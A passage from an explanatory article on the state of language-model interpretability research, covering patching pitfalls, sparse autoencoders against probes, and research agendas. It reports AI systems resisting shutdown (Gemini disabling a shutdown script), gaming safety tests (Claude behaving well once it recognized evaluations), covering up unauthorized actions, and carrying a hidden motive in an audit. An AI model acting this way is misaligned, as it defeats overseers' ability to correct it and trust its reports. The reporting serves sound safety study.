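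The second problem is that an intervention can put the model in a state it never reaches on its own. A variant of the "web legs" model could have two extra numbers in its stream. The first is 1 after "web" and −1 after "ant", but no later component uses it. The second is 0 after both words, but a later component would add any other value to the logit of "8". The model gets its answer from other numbers.

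A researcher now patches the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71) from the run on "web" into the run on "ant". This changes the two numbers from (−1, 0) to (0, 1), and the logit of "8" rises by 1. The patch raises the logit only through a route that the model never uses, so the result doesn't show where the model stores the animal, even though it appears to. Patching the first number alone would not affect the logit, because no component uses that number, and patching the second alone would not affect it, because the second number is 0 in both runs.

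Makelov and colleagues (2023) warned that patching a direction can activate such dormant pathways and so misrepresent the mechanism. Wu and colleagues (2024), whose method the warning was about, replied that its explanations can still be used to predict and control the model's behavior. Méloux and colleagues see this mainly as a disagreement about what an explanation is for. The reply is good if the aim is to steer a model, but a pathway that was inactive when the model gave a particular answer can't be the reason it gave that answer.

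Interventions are also weaker evidence when researchers train them to succeed. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a proof by Sutter and colleagues that methods for matching an algorithm to a network can, in general, find a match even in a random network if the matching is flexible enough. In the fact-editing test that Korznikov and colleagues used, a program also learns which features to change, which may help explain why SAEs with random parts did so well. Replacing "spider" with "ant" in Claude is better evidence in this respect, because the lens's directions came from unrelated texts and the researchers could predict the new answer, "6".

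### Do the features beat a simple probe?

If SAE features match the concepts a model uses, they should be useful. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this by detecting harmful requests in the activations of Gemma 2 9B. They made the task harder with jailbreaks, which are wordings designed to make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse. They also included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous question. The final test used sources of prompts and jailbreaks that had not appeared in training.

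SAE features did worse than an ordinary linear probe on the new prompts. The team had expected them to do well because an ordinary probe can use any pattern in the vector, including accidental ones, while a probe limited to a few meaningful features should have to rely on the right concepts. Given one harmful and one harmless prompt from the new set, the ordinary probe ranked the harmful one higher about 99.9% of the time. The best single SAE feature was usually much worse. A probe with about 20 SAE features was nearly perfect on familiar kinds of prompts but clearly worse on the new ones. Training the SAE further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

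Part of the problem was that the SAE's reconstruction lost information that mattered mainly on the new prompts. When the team trained an ordinary probe on the reconstructed vectors, its score fell by only about 0.002 on familiar prompts but by 0.04 to 0.05 on the new ones.

The SAE did help the team find a flaw in the data. One of the features that best separated the two sets of prompts responded to question marks, which revealed that only the harmless set contained questions. The team corrected the data before the final comparison, so the ordinary probe also benefited from the discovery. Smith and colleagues still gave SAE research a lower priority because of the comparison's result and similar failures elsewhere, but they stressed that they did not consider SAEs useless.

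Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected that the experiment doesn't test whether SAE features are accurate. Even a perfect dictionary might not give better detectors, because the labelers' idea of "harmful" may not be a simple combination of the model's own concepts. A member of the DeepMind team answered that the size of the gap still counts against SAEs, whether the concept is missing from the model or only from the dictionary. The gap seems to be evidence against the usefulness of SAEs, but not against their accuracy. The ordinary probe also had an easier task, since it was trained on labeled examples of exactly what it had to detect.

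Kantamneni and Engels (2025) reached a similar result on many datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. SAE probes sometimes won on a single dataset, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods didn't improve the results consistently. Simple methods could also find flaws in datasets, the task in which SAEs had seemed most promising. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes how encouraging results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once the researchers looked hard for a strong alternative. In one exception, Bricken and colleagues found a slight advantage for SAEs in detecting misuse of biology.

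In 2026, Korznikov and colleagues found that random directions can identify concepts almost as well as learned ones, so success at identifying concepts would have proved little about whether the learned features were real. Natural language autoencoders helped somewhat in the 2026 audit of a model with a hidden motive, which fits the view that such methods are better at suggesting what to look for than at detecting something already known.

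### Which checks did the 2026 studies use?

Random baselines and simple alternatives catch many of these errors, but researchers also need to test an explanation on cases that didn't help produce it. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" scored well because it covered every case where the feature fired, although it also covered many where it didn't. A good test therefore includes near misses, such as "stop here".

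A high average label score can also hide failures. Smith and colleagues imagine an SAE in which a few features that nobody can interpret rebuild the whole vector, while thousands of others each respond to one particular pair of words. Its average label score would be excellent even though its labels would explain almost nothing about the model. Smith and colleagues recommend also weighting each feature's score by how often the feature fires.

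Benchmarks with known answers are a more direct check. Korznikov and colleagues created artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 directions active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, four types of SAE each explained 71% of the variation. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the true directions, and the fourth recovered 43%. All four found mainly the most common ones. So very different dictionaries can reconstruct the activations equally well, even when most of the dictionaries are wrong. But the test assumes that a model's activations are sums of separate, independent features, and that assumption is disputed.

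For real models, researchers can test an explanation using questions whose answers they know. RAVEL, the editing test mentioned above, might edit the model's internal state so that it places Paris in Japan. A good edit changes the country in the model's answer but leaves other facts alone, such as that people in Paris speak French. Since partly random SAEs also do well on RAVEL, even a benchmark with known answers needs a random baseline.

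Another check is to estimate how much a result depends on chance. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders in a Structured Continuous Model* does this for a small network that forecasts financial volatility. It compares the effect of patching a chosen feature with the effect of patching random ones, and calculates confidence intervals by repeating the analysis on random resamples of the data. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also recommends that researchers report every explanation that fits the evidence, if there is more than one. Many of these checks take little compute because they reuse recorded activations.

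Several large studies from 2026 combined some of these methods:

| Study | Compared with | New cases or known answers | Change to the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian lens (Gurnee and colleagues) | Two older lenses, random directions | Six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts | Swapped concepts |
| Natural language autoencoders (Fraser-Taliente and colleagues) | Other auditing tools, random vectors | A model with a planted motive | Added vectors from edited descriptions |
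| Neuron descriptions (Tigges and colleagues) | Random passages | New text written from the descriptions | Replaced activations with predicted ones |
| Neuron circuits (Arora and colleagues) | SAE features | Questions with a known intermediate step | Removed and steered neurons |

All four studies intervened in the original model, so they avoid the reconstruction problem, but compensation or unnatural states could still affect their results. None of their comparisons in the table uses an untrained network.

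Some of the most informative checks came from other researchers. Zhang and Turner's implausible warm start works much like a random baseline, and the reconstruction score of natural language autoencoders failed that test. The Jacobian lens did better in an outside check on Qwen, although for some prompts the swaps couldn't establish that the model went through the intermediate step.

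## How much has been explained, and can the rest be?

Published estimates of how much people understand about large language models range from about 90% to less than 0.01%. Cammarata gave the high figure in October 2026, and Jacob Hilton of ARC responded with the low one that same month, according to the news summary *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). The figures conflict less than they seem to because each is a share of something different.

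| Estimate | Share of what? | What counts as covered? |
|---|---|---|
| About 90% (Cammarata) | Neuron poles in Qwen3-32B | The pole has one main job |
| About 25% (Lindsey and colleagues) | Prompts the researchers tried | The attribution graph gave them satisfying insight |
| At most about 10% (Gurnee and colleagues) | Variation in a Claude model's activations | The active J-lens directions account for it |
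| Less than 0.01% (Hilton) | The inner workings of the best models | Researchers understand them |

The share of readable neurons depends on how one counts, including whether closely related idioms in two languages count as one role or two. In small samples that Cammarata examined more closely, looking only at strong activations, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. Cammarata included a number mainly because early reviewers wanted one, and treats it as a rough indication.

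The share of prompts explained depends on which prompts the researchers picked. It would probably have been higher than a quarter if they had tried only short factual questions, and lower if they had tried long conversations.

A share of variation measures how large the numbers are, which can differ from how much they matter. The J-space, for example, accounts for little of the variation but had most of the influence on two-step questions. A score based on the model's loss can instead overstate how much has been explained because, as Bushnaq points out, the loss can rise only slightly even when most of the model's features are missing.

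### What is 0.01% a share of?

The news summary gives Hilton's figure without a calculation, and there is no agreed unit for measuring "inner workings". One option is to count parameters. The largest network that ARC more or less fully understands has 32 parameters, about 0.000000003% of a model with a trillion. 0.01% of such a model would be 100 million parameters, and nobody has explained a network that large to ARC's standard. Hilton's "less than" is therefore correct by this count, but the figure is probably a judgment about the size of the gap rather than a measurement.

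ARC's goal helps explain why someone there would choose such a low number. Winer (2026) gives a personal account of that goal in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*. ARC hopes to calculate from a model's weights how often the model would do something catastrophic, even if it has never done so in a test. Nobody can yet do this for a leading model. By this standard, a list of neuron labels is useful only if it makes the calculation more accurate.

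### Two models with the same labels

A made-up example shows how someone could label every part of a model and still be unable to predict its behavior. Suppose neuron A has the value 1 when a question is about medicines and 0 otherwise, and neuron B has the value 1 when the user claims to be a nurse. A third neuron makes the model refuse if its input is positive. In two versions of the model, this input is

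model 1: 2A − 1.5B − 1  model 2: 2A − 0.5B − 1.

If an anonymous user asks about medicines, the input is 1 in both models, and both refuse. If a nurse asks, the input is −0.5 in the first model, which answers, and 0.5 in the second, which refuses. The neurons have the same labels in both models: "medicines", "user is a nurse" and "refusal, less likely for nurses". These labels are all correct, but they don't show which model will answer the nurse.

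Here one could simply add the weights to the labels. In a large model, adding all the weights restores the complete record, which nobody can follow, so an explanation has to summarize how the parts combine.

The unlabeled parts can also matter more than their number suggests. Suppose 1,000 neurons affect a choice between "yes" and "no". The 900 labeled ones together favor "yes" by 1, and each of the other 100 adds or subtracts 0.2 at random. Those 100 typically add up to about 2 in either direction (0.2 × √100). A prediction based only on the labeled neurons would be right about 69% of the time, even though they make up 90% of the neurons.

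Winer similarly argues that checking a model neuron by neuron would not rule out deception, because a single neuron can't be deceptive. Deception would come from how the parts interact. Winer therefore wants to split a model into pieces that are both simple and independent of each other.

Knowing where a model stores a concept isn't a full explanation either. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025) describes cases where there was strong evidence that one part of a model stored a concept, but researchers could still change the model's knowledge of that concept by altering a different part.

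### Could AI agents finish the job?

Cammarata attributes the gap largely to weak tools and a mistaken theory. In 2023, Anthropic researchers rated the interpretability of neurons in a small one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. Cammarata reports that neurons look far clearer in today's models, including those with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3. If so, researchers can study neurons and circuits directly and have AI agents test their explanations in large-scale experiments.

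Without automation, even the first step would be impractical. GPT-3 has about 4.7 million neurons, and a person who spent ten minutes on each would need about 390 working years to describe them all. AI agents can work in parallel, as they did for Goodfire's neuron descriptions.

Interactions are harder to cover this way. GPT-3's neurons form about 11 trillion pairs, and many behaviors probably depend on larger groups. Agents couldn't test every interaction, so they would need a good way to find the ones that matter. People would also need a summary of what the agents found, and someone would have to check that the summary was accurate.

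The case for effort and tools would be stronger if agents' explanations predicted what a model does on inputs unlike those used to write them, and if the predictions kept improving as the agents did more work. testingthewaters suggests inputs such as random strings of words, tokens known to make models malfunction, jailbreaks, and sequences with made-up rules that the model has to learn from the prompt. The same post proposes that an explanation should at least be more informative than reading the prompt. The neuron descriptions have done well on new text, but mostly one neuron at a time.

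### Working with partial understanding

Google DeepMind's interpretability team no longer aims for complete reverse engineering. Wiblin, a podcast host who interviewed Neel Nanda in 2025, summarized him as thinking that the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead". The team explained its change of direction in a post, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, December 2025).

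The team was disappointed by the progress of ambitious work, including its own. The obstacles it lists include superposition that spans several layers and parts of a model that compensate when researchers remove others. The errors of sparse autoencoders show no sign of disappearing, and models designed to be interpretable are still too expensive at the scale of leading models. Responses also increasingly depend on random sampling, long conversations and outside tools, which makes the process much more complicated than a single forward pass.

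Part of this list looks different a year later. Researchers who work with a model's own neurons avoid reconstruction error, and some now doubt that superposition is as common as the field believed. The last obstacle has become more serious, because newer models can do more without writing down their reasoning.

The team mainly argues that incomplete understanding is already useful. When Anthropic ran its usual safety tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misbehavior had dropped to 0%. The model had become better at recognizing tests and behaved well to pass them. Researchers subtracted a vector for test awareness from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. They had derived the vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. They understood little about how the model recognized tests, but they could still correct a measurement that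 had stopped working. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* warns that researchers can't easily rule out that the intervention itself causes some of the new behavior in such experiments.

In another case, the team explained a model's behavior without looking inside it. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of math problems and learned that the computer would shut it down before it could finish. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused by two instructions it couldn't both follow, rather than driven by self-preservation. When the researchers tested this explanation by stating in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied. This explains the behavior fairly well, but the approach depends on informative written reasoning, so it may work less well with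 newer models.

Shone and Dunlap used partial understanding of models to check "unlearning", training meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge. They tested models that were supposed to have forgotten facts about cyberattacks. Most of the methods seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and studying individual neurons helped show how.

The DeepMind team wants to judge all interpretability research, including the ambitious kind, by results on such tasks. Its case would be stronger if simple methods kept solving these tasks, and weaker if a model caused harm that only a much fuller explanation would have revealed. Partial understanding is limited here because finding one hidden motive doesn't rule out a second.

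A reader who commented on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* raised a different objection, that researchers who pursue only work with foreseeable benefits may miss the most important discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. The team accepts that this might be true and agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity. But it expects that too many already do, because they enjoy that kind of work most.

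### Is there always a short explanation?

Better tools would not be enough if some of what a model has learned has no short description. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* argues that this is likely. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can keep in mind is perhaps a paragraph long, less than a kilobyte, so it would have to be about a billion times smaller than the model.

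Most files can't be shortened this much. There are 2^(8 trillion) different files of one terabyte but only about 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ different texts of one kilobyte, so only a tiny fraction of the files can have a one-kilobyte description of their own.

But trained weights are not random files, and a few formulas describe nearly everything the modular-addition network's weights do. Explaining one response also doesn't require explaining the whole model. If a model has memorized the birthdays of a million people, no short formula will produce all those dates. But a short description could explain how the model looks one up, and that description plus a single date would explain a particular answer.

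Skills such as judging the tone of a letter may be harder to explain. A model could base that judgment on thousands of weak patterns, each of which slightly changes the result. If no small group accounted for most of the result, any short explanation would leave out much of what decided it.

This would be a limit in principle, since more work could not remove it, but it would be hard to prove. Mathematicians have shown that no general procedure can determine the length of the shortest description of every file, so a failed search for a short explanation doesn't show that none exists. If the error in explanations stopped shrinking even as researchers allowed longer explanations and improved their methods, that would be indirect evidence of a limit. The best evidence against a limit would be a short explanation that predicts a model's behavior on an open-ended task, such as writing a letter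 of condolence. Researchers have neither so far. The closest they have to evidence for a limit is that Gross and colleagues suspect some errors in a small model stay small for no short, understandable reason.

### Why Anthropic changed course

In 2025, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote of the "tantalizing possibility" of understanding the inner workings of AI systems before they become overwhelmingly powerful. For years, the company's interpretability team aimed to explain models fully by splitting them into understandable components and describing how these work together. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 3, 2026) reports that the team's priorities have shifted substantially over the past year. The team now puts more weight on work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

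One reason is that reading a model's text is becoming a less reliable way to catch problems. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The company therefore wants to develop monitoring methods that inspect activations directly.

Another reason is that companies now have incidents to investigate. Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems, and have tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Lindsey writes that these investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or on what in its context led to the decision. An investigator needs to explain one series of actions, perhaps within days, and can't wait for a complete account of the model.

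The team also studies models at other levels of description. The Jacobian lens and natural language autoencoders are probably good examples, because they describe what a vector contains without breaking down the calculation that produced it. Similarly, a psychologist can explain a person's decision by their beliefs without tracing nerve cells. Such explanations can be short, but researchers still have to test whether the concepts in them affected the behavior.

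These reasons mostly concern what is urgent. They are therefore weaker evidence than DeepMind's disappointment about whether anyone can fully explain a model.

### Who still wants a complete explanation?

ARC still does, though people might not be able to read its explanations. Under the plan Winer describes, researchers would monitor training to detect structure as it enters the weights, and use that structure to improve a program that estimates the model's behavior. They would then train the model until the estimated chance of a catastrophe was acceptably low. Because this estimate is a number, an explanation too long for anyone to read might still be useful.

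The program isn't allowed to assume that inputs it hasn't tried will turn out like those it has. For example, a model's good behavior on 100 random prompts doesn't count as evidence about its behavior on other prompts. ARC already has a method that estimates the average output of one kind of feed-forward network from its weights more efficiently than running the network on samples. But the method is for networks with random weights and simple random inputs. Trained networks contain structure that the program would have to take into account, and no formula describes the prompts that people type into a chatbot.

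Two of the largest teams have moved away from complete explanations, but other researchers see more reason for hope than they did a few years ago. Cammarata, at Goodfire, describes an image classifier as the first sizable network he feels he mostly understands. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI took another route toward complete explanations in 2025, when they trained sparse models whose circuits are small from the start. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI has held talks about buying or working with Goodfire, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

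### What only the developers can check

Every leading AI company now has a team that tries to work out what its own AI is doing, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Outsiders can prompt Claude or ChatGPT and read the responses, but they can't record or change activations because the companies don't release the weights. When outside researchers checked the Jacobian lens, for example, they had to use Qwen and Gemma, so they couldn't confirm any particular finding about Claude.

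Outsiders also can't check whether the findings about neurons hold for closed models. testingthewaters suggests that the findings may no longer apply if developers switch to fully recurrent designs, which feed their own internal state back into the calculation. A user who wants to know why a closed model gave a particular answer can change words in the prompt and see what happens, but only the developer, or someone with the developer's permission, can look for the algorithm behind the answer.

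### Why training produced a mechanism

Even someone with the weights may not be able to tell where a mechanism came from. In the example with the nurse, the weight of −1.5 explains why the first model answers, but not why training set the weight to −1.5 instead of −0.5. The training data may have contained many helpful replies to nurses, or the weight may be a side effect of something else the model learned. To find out, a researcher would need the training data and perhaps copies of the model from earlier in training. For instance, the likely cause of Claude Opus 4.6's unexpected replies in Russian was in the training data, not the activations.

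Researchers also have no general theory of how training builds circuits. *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026) starts from the idea that circuits compete during training somewhat as organisms do under natural selection. But the theory's predictions vary greatly depending on what counts as a circuit, and the obvious definitions don't seem consistent. The essay concludes that researchers first need a clearer account of what the units of computation are.

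The answer matters to developers, who want to know what a change in training will do before they make it. Shone and Dunlap found that additional training tends to reuse functions that neurons already had, which could help researchers trace new behavior to older parts of the model. Lindsey writes that one reason for Anthropic's new priorities is to predict how training will shape a model's behavior. Lindsey also writes that training meant to improve a model's character often changes its behavior only in narrow contexts.
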